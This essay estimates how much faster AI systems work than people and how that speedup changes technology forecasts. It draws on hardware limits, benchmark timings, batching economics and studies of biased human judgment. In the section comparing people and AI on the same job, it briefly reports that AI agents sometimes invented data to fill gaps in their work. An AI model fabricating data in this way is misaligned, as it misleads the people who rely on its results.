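The 100 microseconds in Erdil's calculation result from keeping each chip busy, which companies do to keep tokens cheap. Jacob Steinhardt had already worked out how fast a model could run if its owner spread the work over more chips, in *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022), where a forward pass is the computation that produces one token. Steinhardt divides each matrix into blocks and gives each block to a separate GPU, using between 512 and 2,048 GPUs. One multiplication then takes about 4 to 5 microseconds on A100s. A model with 160 multiplications in a row needs about 0.7 milliseconds per token,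 nearly 30 times less than Erdil's figure for the time per token. By comparison, a person takes around 250 milliseconds to read a word.

An owner can make the model faster still by using the hardware less efficiently. If each GPU gets blocks half as long and half as wide, and handles half as many requests at once, it has an eighth of the work to do. Such small pieces halve its efficiency, so it finishes in a quarter of the time. In general, letting efficiency drop by a factor of k makes the model k² times faster. Steinhardt expected this to continue until fixed delays of one or two microseconds per multiplication became the bottleneck.

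These delays turn out to be the main obstacle, and they grow with the number of chips. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple formula for the time per token on N GPUs:

time = 2a(√N − 1) + m/N

Here m is the time one GPU would need to read the whole model from its memory, and sharing the model among N chips divides this time by N. The other term is the cost of communication. Its constant a is the number of layers, times the number of times per layer that the chips must combine their results, times the delay for one message between neighbouring chips. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, and 80 layers. With four exchanges per layer and a message delay of one microsecond, a is 0.32 milliseconds. On H100 chips, m is about 42 milliseconds. The formula then gives these speeds:

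| GPUs | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.5 | 47 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 155 |
| 26 | 4.3 | 235 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 162 |
| 400 | 12.3 | 82 |

Past 26 GPUs, adding more makes the model slower. The formula is crude, and a better network layout would reduce the penalty for very large clusters. Still, it shows why nobody could keep quadrupling the speed by halving efficiency. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a short summary of the paper, gives the rule of thumb that speed falls with the square root of a model's size and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. On the same kind of chip, a model 100 times as large would run about a tenth as fast.

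Light crosses a metre in about three nanoseconds, so when two chips in the same cabinet take a microsecond to exchange a message, electronics and communication software account for nearly all of the delay. Engineers could shorten it a great deal before reaching the limit set by the speed of light.

### Building a circuit for every connection

An engineer who works on AI chips argued in the discussion under Erdil's post that the brain can work with slow parts because it has dedicated wiring for each connection, whereas a GPU reuses the same circuits for different parts of a model. An H100 has about 560,000 circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Giving every parameter in a 175-billion-parameter model its own circuit would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 has. The engineer calculated that such a machine, built with 2024 manufacturing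 methods, could run one to two million times as fast as the brain.

At the H100's actual clock speed of 1.755 gigahertz, the engineer's calculation gives a speedup of about 280,000, well short of a million. The engineer assumed that a quick human reaction takes about 300 milliseconds and passes through about 187 layers of neurons. At roughly ten ticks per layer, a million-fold speedup would need a clock of 6.25 gigahertz. The engineer also didn't expect anyone to build the machine, because running many slower models on the same silicon earns far more money.

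Another commenter defended the comparison between neurons and chips by citing power density. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If the working silicon is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, 100,000 times the brain's figure of about 0.01. Engineers can generally turn extra power into extra clock speed up to about 5 gigahertz. On this view, the brain runs far slower than its computation would allow, and silicon could run the same computation much faster.

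The ratio of 100,000 is an upper limit on the speedup, because silicon uses more energy for each operation. By Erdil's figures, an H100 needs 35 times the brain's power for about the same amount of arithmetic, which reduces the limit to roughly 3,000. The need for cooling would reduce it further. A chip is a thin sheet with a cooler attached, and a solid litre of silicon at the same power density would give off a megawatt of heat.

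Branwen argues more generally that the designs of 2025 were far from what physics permits. Companies could build chips with one model's parameters wired permanently into the circuits, run them at much higher clock speeds while immersed in coolant, or send signals by light. They could also cut the number of steps, for example by retraining a model into a single network of logic gates with no separate layers, or by giving it a vocabulary so large that a whole program takes only a few tokens. Branwen wouldn't be surprised if, together, these changes cut a programming task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. That would be a further 150-fold speedup, though it is a guess about techniques that nobody has combined.

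Erdil did not dispute that AI could think faster than people. When one commenter predicted AI that would think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than a human, Erdil called the claim too ill-defined to be true, but said that if something like it came true, it would be because of throughput or better software. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether clock speeds are evidence for fast minds.

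### How large a fast mind can be

Erdil answered the engineer's estimate of a millionfold speedup by pointing out that giving every connection its own circuit takes up space, which signals need time to cross. A machine with 10¹⁵ multiplying circuits, a generous allowance for a human-level mind, would need nearly two billion times the area of an H100 chip. An H100 covers about 1,000 square millimetres, so the machine would need around 2 square kilometres of silicon. Light crosses one kilometre about 300,000 times a second, so a signal could cross the machine at most that often. The engineer had put the brain's rate at 1,000 steps a second, so the speedup would be at most 300, and lower if each step needed several crossings.

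The same reasoning limits how large a machine can be at a given speedup. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the time of one step in the brain. If every step requires a signal to cross the whole machine, then the machine's width multiplied by its speedup cannot exceed 300 kilometres. A mind running a million times as fast as a person would have to fit within 30 centimetres. At 10,000 times human speed it could be 30 metres wide, and at 1,000 times, 300 metres.

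The engineer replied that modern chips don't run on a single clock, and that designers would spread the circuits over some 10,000 separate chips, with a cluster for each layer and optical links between them. Erdil answered that the delay for each token would be about the same. Each is partly right, because signals still have to cover the distance but a sensible layout shortens it. If 200 layers share the 2 square kilometres, each occupies a square about 100 metres across. If signals only have to cross their own layer and pass to the next, the system could sustain a speedup of about 3,000.

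Stacking the silicon would shorten the distances much more, as Erdil acknowledged. At 300,000 ticks a second, a chip the size of an H100 would run almost 6,000 times slower than usual. If its power use fell in proportion, it would give off about a tenth of a watt, so stacking might not overheat it. Two square kilometres of silicon a millimetre thick would make a cube less than 13 metres wide, and light would cross it fast enough for a speedup of about 24,000. But running the chips at that speed would take around 17 gigawatts, the output of 17 large power stations. A smaller machine can run faster, but it has less surface to shed heat from. Chips that use much less energy per operation would give off less heat, which would allow a smaller, faster machine.

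Erdil's machine may also be larger than necessary. AI Impacts estimates that the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses. With one circuit per synapse, the flat machine would be about half as wide and could run about twice as fast.

### The range of possible speedups

We can compare all these estimates if we assume that the machine takes as many steps as the brain to reach a given thought. The speedup is then the length of a brain step divided by the length of a machine step. The table shows the speedup for both brain step lengths used above, the one-millisecond synapse delay and the 10-millisecond gap between spikes.

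| What sets the length of a step | Length of a step | Speedup (1 ms brain step) | Speedup (10 ms brain step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tick of a chip's clock | 1 nanosecond | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1,000 ticks, as in Yudkowsky and Soares | 1 microsecond | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Light crossing a kilometre, as in Erdil's reply | 3.3 microseconds | 300 | 3,000 |
| One multiplication spread over a GPU cluster, as in Steinhardt | 4.5 microseconds | 220 | 2,200 |
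| One multiplication on a busy GPU, as in Erdil's post | 100 microseconds | 10 | 100 |

The top row is an upper limit that only a very small machine with extremely efficient parts could approach. Speedups in the thousands look physically possible for a purpose-built machine the size of a building, although nobody has built one or knows how to write the program it would run. The bottom two rows use ordinary GPUs, but their speedups are just as hypothetical, because a language model does not take the same steps as a brain. It may need thousands of tokens for something a person sees at a glance, or a few tokens for something that takes a person an hour.

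The figures in the table also don't guarantee that a machine will think faster than a person. According to Erdil, chess programs running on ordinary computers around 1997 could match the best human players only if they had vastly more time. Yudkowsky considers it possible that the first advanced AI will think more slowly than people, even while running on a large share of the world's computers.

Hardware therefore supplies an upper range for s when correcting a forecast. A reader who divides 2000 years by a million is relying on a machine that doesn't exist. Designing that machine and building the factories to make its chips would also take physical time, which belongs in the timeline.

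## Measuring the speedup of existing AI systems

The hardware estimates of the speedup range from 10 to 10 million because nobody knows how many machine steps correspond to one step in a brain. Timing existing AI systems avoids that problem. We can compare how fast a person and a model produce words, or how long each takes to finish the same job. Both comparisons give much smaller speedups than most of the hardware estimates. Their results differ from each other because producing text is only part of doing a job.

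In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind call for researchers to measure response speed across the whole range of mental tasks. They point out that speed depends partly on hardware and network connections and partly on how a system approaches a problem. A measured speedup therefore applies to a particular combination of model, chips and settings.

### Words per minute

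*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute silently and 183 aloud. Typing is much slower, averaging 52 words a minute among the 168,000 volunteers in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal et al., 2018). The volunteers were copying sentences shown on their screens, so people who also have to think of what to say are presumably slower still.

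A token is about three quarters of a word, so one token a second is about 45 words a minute. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second on its highest effort setting. The company's page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists 103 tokens a second for Anthropic's strongest general model.

Customers can pay for more speed. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times faster at double the price per token. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers the same speedup for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that Ultrafast, a quicker service, runs Astra on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at up to eight times its standard speed of 54 tokens a second, which would be about 430 tokens a second.

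Specialised chips give larger speedups. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol generates up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times the standard speed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a smaller programming model that generates more than 1,000 tokens a second, also on Cerebras chips.

| System | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of typing | Multiple of reading aloud | Multiple of silent reading |
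|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54 | 2,430 | 47 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 103 | 4,635 | 89 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | about 430 | 19,400 | 370 | 106 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 750 | 33,750 | 650 | 184 | 142 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,000 | 45,000 | 865 | 246 | 189 |

At 750 tokens a second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, about a fifteenth of the 20 milliseconds in Erdil's calculation for ordinary GPUs. A GPU keeps most of a model's parameters on separate memory chips and fetches them again for every token. Cerebras instead makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its 900,000 processing cores. GPT-5.6 Sol is too big for one wafer, so Cerebras splits its layers across several wafers and passes each token's intermediate results from one wafer to the next (Cerebras, 2026).

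Small models can run faster still. In February 2026 the start-up Taalas presented a chip with an 8-billion-parameter model wired permanently into its circuits, one of the designs Branwen had suggested. The chip produced about 17,000 tokens a second, more than 3,000 times the speed of silent reading, but the model was far weaker than the best models of its time.

The speedups in the table vary widely with the human activity used for comparison. Typing is the least informative because people type more slowly than they think. Silent reading is a better comparison because people usually read only as fast as they can understand. By that measure, the models in the table are 10 to 190 times as fast as a person.

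A system that produces text quickly is not necessarily quick at everything. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten abilities that psychologists test in people. One is speed, which covers reading and writing as well as reaction time, comparing two pictures and moving a pointer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned 3 of the 10 points for speed, although GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%.

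### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2025) measures human behaviour in bits, because words are an awkward unit for comparing speech with, say, solving a puzzle. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A good typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

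Zheng and Meister found that people process information at similar rates in very different activities. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A champion at solving the cube blindfolded inspects it for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, taking in roughly 12 bits a second. The order of a shuffled pack of cards contains 226 bits, and a memory champion who learns it in under 13 seconds takes in about 18 bits a second. The senses collect about a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister call this gap a paradox because it is hard to see why a brain with billions of neurons should act so slowly.

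The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. Staying upright or recovering from a stumble takes constant, rapid control of many muscles, without deliberate choice. Counting that control would raise the total a great deal. The objection matters less for research, where we want to speed up the deliberate choices.

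Another difficulty is that the number of bits depends on how predictable we assume the next item is. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé et al., 2019) compared speech in 17 languages and found an average of about 39 bits a second when each syllable is predicted only from the one before it. Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per character assumes a reader who uses much more of the context, and it gives about 13 bits a second for ordinary speech.

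At the same one bit per character, each token a language model produces carries almost 4 bits, so Astra's 54 tokens a second come to about 200 bits a second and Sol Ultrafast's 750 to about 2,800. These are 20 and 280 times the human rate. But the calculation converts typing and model output to bits in the same way, so it only compares the models with a typist who does 120 words a minute. It isn't independent evidence of a speedup, and it still counts every word of a rambling chain of reasoning as useful output.

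The bit estimate does provide a check on the hardware argument. People's deliberate output is slow across typing, puzzles and memory contests, so slow fingers can't be the only cause.

### People and AI on the same job

The best available estimate of s comes from timing people and AI systems on the same work. The largest such comparison, *GDPval* by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), uses tasks such as legal briefs, engineering designs and care plans, collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, while GPT-5 took four and a half minutes, about 90 times faster. In blind comparisons, other experts judged GPT-5's work at least as good as the professional's 39% of the time.

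Three months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 71% of comparisons and worked more than 11 times as fast. If the professionals again took 404 minutes on average, GPT-5.2 took up to 37 minutes, around eight times as long as GPT-5, but did better work.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar ratio in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, which compared AI agents with 48 human workers on jobs including data analysis, writing and design. The agents needed 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. They wrote programs for almost everything, even visual design, which people did by hand and eye. The agents' work was worse than the humans', and they sometimes invented data to fill gaps.

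Experiments can also give AI systems and people the same amount of time and compare the results. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) did this with seven problems in machine-learning research and 61 human experts. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they made poorer use of the extra hours. Newer models can keep a long project going much better than those from 2024, but the result still shows that a single speedup may not hold for both short and long jobs.

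AI agents have done some computer work more slowly than people. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) studied agents that operate ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. The agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few, so s was well below 1. They stopped to reason before each action, and even the best took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

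The delays have been shrinking since then. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a harder set of tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes Astra as faster than its user at chores such as finding a pediatrician or an apartment, but the OSWorld figures can't confirm this because they compare one model with another.

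### Why finished work gains less than text

Much of the text a modern model writes is hidden reasoning that it produces before it answers. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5.2 on its maximum setting took 232 seconds to begin its answer. At 103 tokens a second, it could write about 24,000 tokens, or 18,000 words, in that time.

Suppose the answer is 300 words long. Fable writes those words in four seconds, but its hidden reasoning brings the total time to just under four minutes. Someone who already knows what to say can type 300 words in a little under six minutes. The model is therefore 89 times as fast as the typist if we count only the visible text, but only about 1.5 times as fast if we include the hidden reasoning. The second figure understates the model's speedup because it leaves out the typist's own thinking time, but it shows that the speed of the text is a poor guide to how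 long the whole job takes.

The speedup depends on the setting as well as the model. On its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes for an average task in Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, while the median for comparable models was 13 minutes, but it also had the highest score. Customers who want the best answer often have to accept a lower speedup.

AI systems also spend time on things other than generating text, such as running a program, opening a file or waiting for a website. We can estimate this time from tests in which only the chips changed. Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol on its own hardware with the same model on OpenAI's standard service. Text generation was up to 14 times faster on Cerebras hardware, but GDPval tasks finished only 5.6 times faster. If text generation was 14 times faster throughout the tasks and nothing else sped up, about 12% of the original time was spent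 on other things. Even instantaneous text generation would then make the tasks less than nine times as fast.

Cerebras found a bigger gain, 6.9 times, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that need more reasoning and fewer tools. A comparison of two different models gave a similar result. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports that Sol on Cerebras chips answered all the questions in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Sol generated text 11 times as fast but completed the exam only about seven times as fast. Cerebras sells the chips and ran these tests itself, so the figures may overstate the overall speedup, but even these figures are well below the gain in text speed.

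Failed attempts also take time. If Astra spends 40 minutes on each attempt at an OSWorld task, succeeds 72.6% of the time, and can start again whenever it fails, each success takes about 55 minutes on average. For Sol, which spends 75 minutes per attempt, the average is 114 minutes. Retrying only helps if someone notices the failure and the next attempt has a fair chance of succeeding.

Checking by people can cancel most of the speedup. The GDPval experts needed about 109 minutes to review a piece of work. Let H be the time a human needs to do the task, M the model's time, R the time for a review, and w the share of attempts that are good enough. If a person reviews each attempt and asks for another until one is good enough, the expected time is (M + R)/w. The overall speedup is then

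wH/(M + R).

For GPT-5 this comes to 0.39 × 404/(4.5 + 109), or about 1.4, although the model alone was 90 times as fast as the expert. With GPT-5.2's figures and the same review time, the speedup is about 2. A perfect model that answered instantly would reach only 404/109, or 3.7. Faster chips can't raise that limit, because all the remaining time is spent on review.

The right ratio therefore depends on the forecast. If people will approve every result, the relevant speedup includes their review time. If AI systems check one another's work, the reviews speed up too.

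### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

The owner of a cluster can partly choose how fast each copy of a model runs by changing how many requests the chips process together in a batch. To produce one token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, but they can use the same reading for hundreds of requests. Each additional request still adds some work, and none of the requests gets its next token until the whole batch is done. Larger batches therefore raise total throughput but slow every copy down.

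Suppose that at each step a cluster needs 5 milliseconds to read the parameters and pass results between its chips, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each copy of the model in the batch. With b copies, a step takes 5 + 0.1b milliseconds and produces b tokens. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The last two columns of the table assume that a job takes a million tokens, each depending on the ones before.

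| Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Time for one job | Time for 450 separate jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 | 1.4 hours | 27 days |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.8 hours | 25 hours |
| 450 | 20 | 9,000 | 13.9 hours | 13.9 hours |

An owner with 450 unrelated jobs will finish soonest by running 450 slow copies at once, which takes 13.9 hours. If the project is a chain of ten jobs, each building on the last, a slow copy needs almost six days, and a copy running in a group of 50 needs 28 hours. Going from 450 copies to 50 makes each copy five times as fast and reduces total output by 44%. Few owners would find it worthwhile to go from 50 copies to one, which only doubles the speed and cuts the remaining output by 96%.

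Prices follow the same pattern. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists half the standard rate for work that can wait and twice the standard rate for Fast mode. A customer who can wait therefore gets four times as many tokens for the same money as one who uses Fast mode. Prices include profit and reflect demand, so they are only a rough guide to what the speed costs to provide.

Buying more chips reliably raises throughput but, as Erdil's formula showed, speeds up a single copy only up to a point, so the trade-off between speed and throughput remains.

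### The cost of speed for an emulation

Hanson expected a different tradeoff for emulations. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains the argument, which Hanson was then developing for the book *The Age of Em*. An emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power, but its brain's contents take up the same amount of memory at any speed.

Let C be the yearly cost of computing at human speed and M the yearly cost of memory. An emulation with speedup s costs Cs + M per physical year, which is C + M/s per subjective year. At high speeds M/s is close to zero, so a subjective year costs about C whether it takes a month or a minute. A hundred emulations at human speed would cost slightly more than one running a hundred times as fast, because they need a hundred sets of memory.

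Slowing an emulation down saves money only until its memory costs as much as its computing, at s = M/C. Below that speed, memory makes up most of the cost. Hanson estimated this speed at about a ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth, based on 2015 prices and estimates of the brain's capacity. An emulation running at the middle estimate since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

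Language models don't follow Hanson's rule. Fable's fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token, so at top speed, running one copy for an hour costs five times as much, rather than the 2.5 times that the rule predicts. Much of the difference probably arises because fewer copies run together in fast mode. Copies that run together share the expense of reading the model's parameters, so each copy's share is larger when there are fewer of them. Emulations have less to share because each has its own brain. Hanson's rule would also fail at speeds close to the limits of the hardware, where adding computing power no longer increases speed in proportion.

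### Ten to a hundred times human speed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the best-known figure for how fast advanced AI will work. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from an earlier essay of his. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields and would run as millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software might slow it down.

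Amodei gives the figure as part of a definition and does not derive it from measurements. He also uses it loosely. In one sentence of the essay, he describes AI systems as able to operate hundreds of times faster than people, then supposes that a country of them takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Ten is only the bottom of the range in his definition.

For text alone, existing models already match the range. The ordinary services in the table are 10 to 19 times as fast as silent reading, and the fastest ones are more than 100 times as fast. Models read faster than they write because they can process the words of a document in parallel. The measured speedups are lower for acting. GPT-5.2 and the agents that Wang and colleagues tested finished whole jobs about 10 times as fast as people. If faster chips sped up GPT-5.2 as much as they did Sol, it would be about 60 times as fast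 as people.

Failed attempts reduce these speedups. Multiplying each speedup by the share of good results lowers GPT-5's from 90 to 35, GPT-5.2's from 11 to 8, and the hypothetical one from 60 to a little over 40. The agents in Wang and colleagues' comparison also did worse work than the people, so their speedup of 8.5 might fall to around 5.

A reasonable estimate of today's speedup is therefore about 5 to 50 on office and research work that AI systems can complete on a computer, with about 10 as a single figure for ordinary services. When a person has to review every result, 1 to 4 is more realistic. Most of the comparisons with people date from 2025, and the models have changed considerably since. Newer systems write faster and fail less often, but they also reason for longer, so their speedup could be higher or lower.

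## Converting the years, and the mistakes people make

Once we have an estimate of s, converting years of thought into calendar time takes a single division:

physical time = subjective time / s

The table shows the results for one year of thought and for the two example forecasts. It treats both forecasts as pure thought, with no waiting time.

| Speedup (s) | 1 year of thought | 20 years of thought | 2000 years of thought |
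|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 73 days | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 17.5 hours | 73 days |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 17.5 hours |

The 2000-year technology takes a hundred times as long as the 20-year one at every speedup s, but how much this matters depends on s. At s = 10, about the speed of today's ordinary AI services, people could expect the 20-year technology in two years, and nobody now alive would see the 2000-year one. At s = 100, the 2000-year technology is 20 years away, so it deserves as much attention as we now give a 20-year forecast. At s = 1,000,000, both arrive within a day, and a government would gain almost nothing by preparing for one before the other.

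We can also divide a forecast by a deadline to find the speedup needed to meet it. Fitting 2,000 years of thought into a 40-year career takes a speedup of 50, the top of the estimated range for existing AI systems. Fitting it into one year takes a speedup of 2,000, and into one day about 730,000. Fitting 20 years of thought into one day takes a speedup of about 7,300.

Uncertainty about s matters more for long forecasts. If s is between 5 and 50, the estimated range for existing systems, the 20-year technology is between five months and four years away, and many plans could cope with either. The 2000-year technology is between 40 and 400 years away.

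We multiply calendar time by s to get the amount of thought it can hold. At s = 1,000,000, a week holds about 19,000 years of thought, and 20 calendar years hold 20 million, more than 60 times as long as our species has existed. Even at s = 100, 20 calendar years hold 2000 years of thought.

The arithmetic is easy, but people who rely on their intuition instead get it wrong in predictable ways.

### Misjudging the time saved

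Raising the average speed on a road from 30 to 40 kilometres an hour saves drivers five minutes over 10 kilometres, while raising it from 70 to 110 saves about three. Most people think the second change saves more time. *Professionally biased* (Peer and Solomon, 2012) takes this example from the psychologist Ola Svenson, who named the error the time-saving bias. People underestimate the time they save by speeding up from a low speed and overestimate it when they are already going fast.

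If a driver covers a distance D and raises the speed from V₁ to V₂, then

time saved = D(1/V₁ − 1/V₂) = D(V₂ − V₁)/(V₁V₂)

In 1970, Svenson asked people to judge such savings without calculating and looked for a formula that matched their answers. *The time-saving bias* reports that, for a given distance, the judged saving was proportional to (V₂ − V₁)/V₂, where V₁ is the original speed and V₂ is the new one. People failed to divide by V₁ as well, so they didn't allow for how little time was left to save when the driver was already going fast.

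Svenson's formula for intuitive judgments gives 0.9 whether the speedup s rises from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. Someone who judged speedups this way would expect each tenfold rise to save the same amount of time, which would badly distort a technology forecast. For work that takes 20 years of thought, the three rises actually save 18 years, 1.8 years and 66 days. Once the researchers think ten times as fast as people, further speedups can save at most the remaining two years in total.

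Nobody seems to have tested the bias with speedups this large, but it appears in several practical settings. Peer and Solomon studied 30 taxi drivers in Jerusalem and 30 students who drove. Solomon hailed the taxis and questioned the drivers during a trip of about six kilometres. On average, the taxi drivers thought going 10 kilometres an hour faster would save 1.54 minutes, when the correct figure was 0.72. The students, who answered a questionnaire about the same route, guessed 4.13 minutes, when the correct figure was 0.82. Experience may have helped the taxi drivers, but they were also judging a real journey, while the students had to imagine one.

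The "correct" figures are based on each driver's own estimate of their average speed, which was far too high. The taxi drivers thought they averaged 69 kilometres an hour, but their receipts showed about 30. At that speed, going 10 kilometres an hour faster would have saved about 3.2 minutes, twice what they guessed. A forecaster can make the same mistake by assuming that AI systems already do most of the thinking in a field. If people still do most of it, the big time savings are yet to come.

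People also make the error when they drive. *The time-saving bias* describes a simulator experiment in which participants tried to drive fast enough to save exactly three minutes compared with driving at 30 or 100 kilometres an hour. The bias affected the speeds they chose.

People make the same error when they judge productivity, which is closer to research than driving is. Svenson, Lindholm Öjmyr and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive bias and attitude distortion of a priority decision*, asked 204 students which of two emergency rooms should get money for improvements, with the aim of saving as much of the doctors' time as possible. Each room treated 5,000 patients a month. The improvements would raise the number of patients a doctor treated in ten hours from 15 to 30 in one room and from 25 to 55 in the other. Improving the slower room would save about 1,670 hours a month and improving the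 faster one about 1,090, but 78% of the students chose the faster room.

Political attitudes explain part of this result. The researchers described one room as public and the other as privately owned, and swapped the descriptions for half of the students. When the faster room was public, 87% chose it, compared with 69% when it was private, so most students chose wrongly in both cases. Only 6.3% corrected their decision after the calculation was explained.

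Svenson's explanation, according to The Psychologist, is that people compare ratios. Going from 25 patients to 55 multiplies output by 2.2, while going from 15 to 30 only doubles it. Comparing ratios gives the right answer when both options start from the same point, so people have often seen it work. With speedups, comparing ratios makes going from 10 times faster to 1,000,000 times faster look far more important than going from normal speed to 10 times faster, although it saves only a ninth as much time.

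Time saved is not always what matters, however. For the 2000-year technology, going from s = 1 to s = 10 saves 1,800 years but still leaves 200, which is too long for anyone now alive to see it. Going from 10 to 100 saves only 180 years, but it brings the technology within many people's lifetimes. And the amount of thought that fits in a fixed period grows in direct proportion to speed, so by that measure returns do not diminish.

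### Extending a curve as a straight line

The conversion table assumes that s stays constant. If s keeps rising, people are likely to make another mistake, exponential growth bias. They treat something that keeps doubling as if it grew by the same amount each time, so they expect far too little growth.

A well-known puzzle shows how tempting this is. A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 48 days. When did it cover half the lake? The answer is 47 days, but many people want to say 24. Svenson and colleagues included the puzzle in a short reasoning test they gave to the students in the emergency-room experiment. Students who did better on the test made worse decisions about the emergency rooms, so being good at one kind of puzzle doesn't protect people from the other error.

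Svenson's theory of numerical judgment predicts that people try addition and straight lines before multiplication or curves. Straight lines take less effort and are often close enough, because a short piece of most curves is nearly straight.

In an example with invented numbers, AI researchers begin at human speed, and their speedup doubles at the start of each later year. They do one year of thinking in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. After n years, they have done 2ⁿ − 1 years of thinking. A forecaster who sees the speedup rise from 1 to 2 and extrapolates linearly expects it to reach 3 in the third year and 4 in the fourth.

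| | s doubles every year | s rises by 1 every year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to do 20 years of thought | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| Time to do 2000 years of thought | 11 years | 63 years |

The straight line is a reasonable guide for the shorter forecast, but for the longer one it gives almost six times the true figure. The forecaster would also get little warning, because the researchers do less than 2% of the thinking (31 of the 2000 years) in the first five years and almost half of it in the eleventh.

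Some trends stop doubling, as serial processor speed did around 2004, and a forecaster who expects every curve to keep doubling will make the opposite mistake. It is safer to calculate the date under both assumptions and compare the answers.

### Mistaking saved effort for saved time

Using AI does not seem to give people an accurate sense of how much time it saves. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 24 short tasks, such as finding a spelling mistake or summarising an article. One group of 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without help. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

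On average, people expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task, but there was no clear difference in time between those who used it and those who worked alone. People had predicted their unaided times well, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than they expected. They thought a highly intelligent human helper would save them only 17 seconds, far less than they expected from AI. The worst case was a logic puzzle, where people expected AI to save them over two minutes but took almost two minutes longer with it, mostly because GPT-4o's answers were long and hard to follow.

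People who used AI did find the work easier, rating their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time, because an easy task doesn't feel long. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

The same team ran a larger set of experiments, with 2,691 participants, in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026). People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved them 7.5, a saving small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, AI made them ten seconds slower. Practice with AI made their judgment worse. People who had just done two tasks with AI chose to use it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they were less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Their judgments of effort did not clearly change, which counts somewhat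 against the idea that people infer time from effort.

People may be thinking of the machine's speed and forgetting how long their own part of the job takes. In the larger study, they spent about 49 seconds writing their requests and 38 seconds dealing with the replies. In the smaller one, GPT-4o took 2.89 seconds to answer, so even a model that answered instantly would have saved less than three seconds per task.

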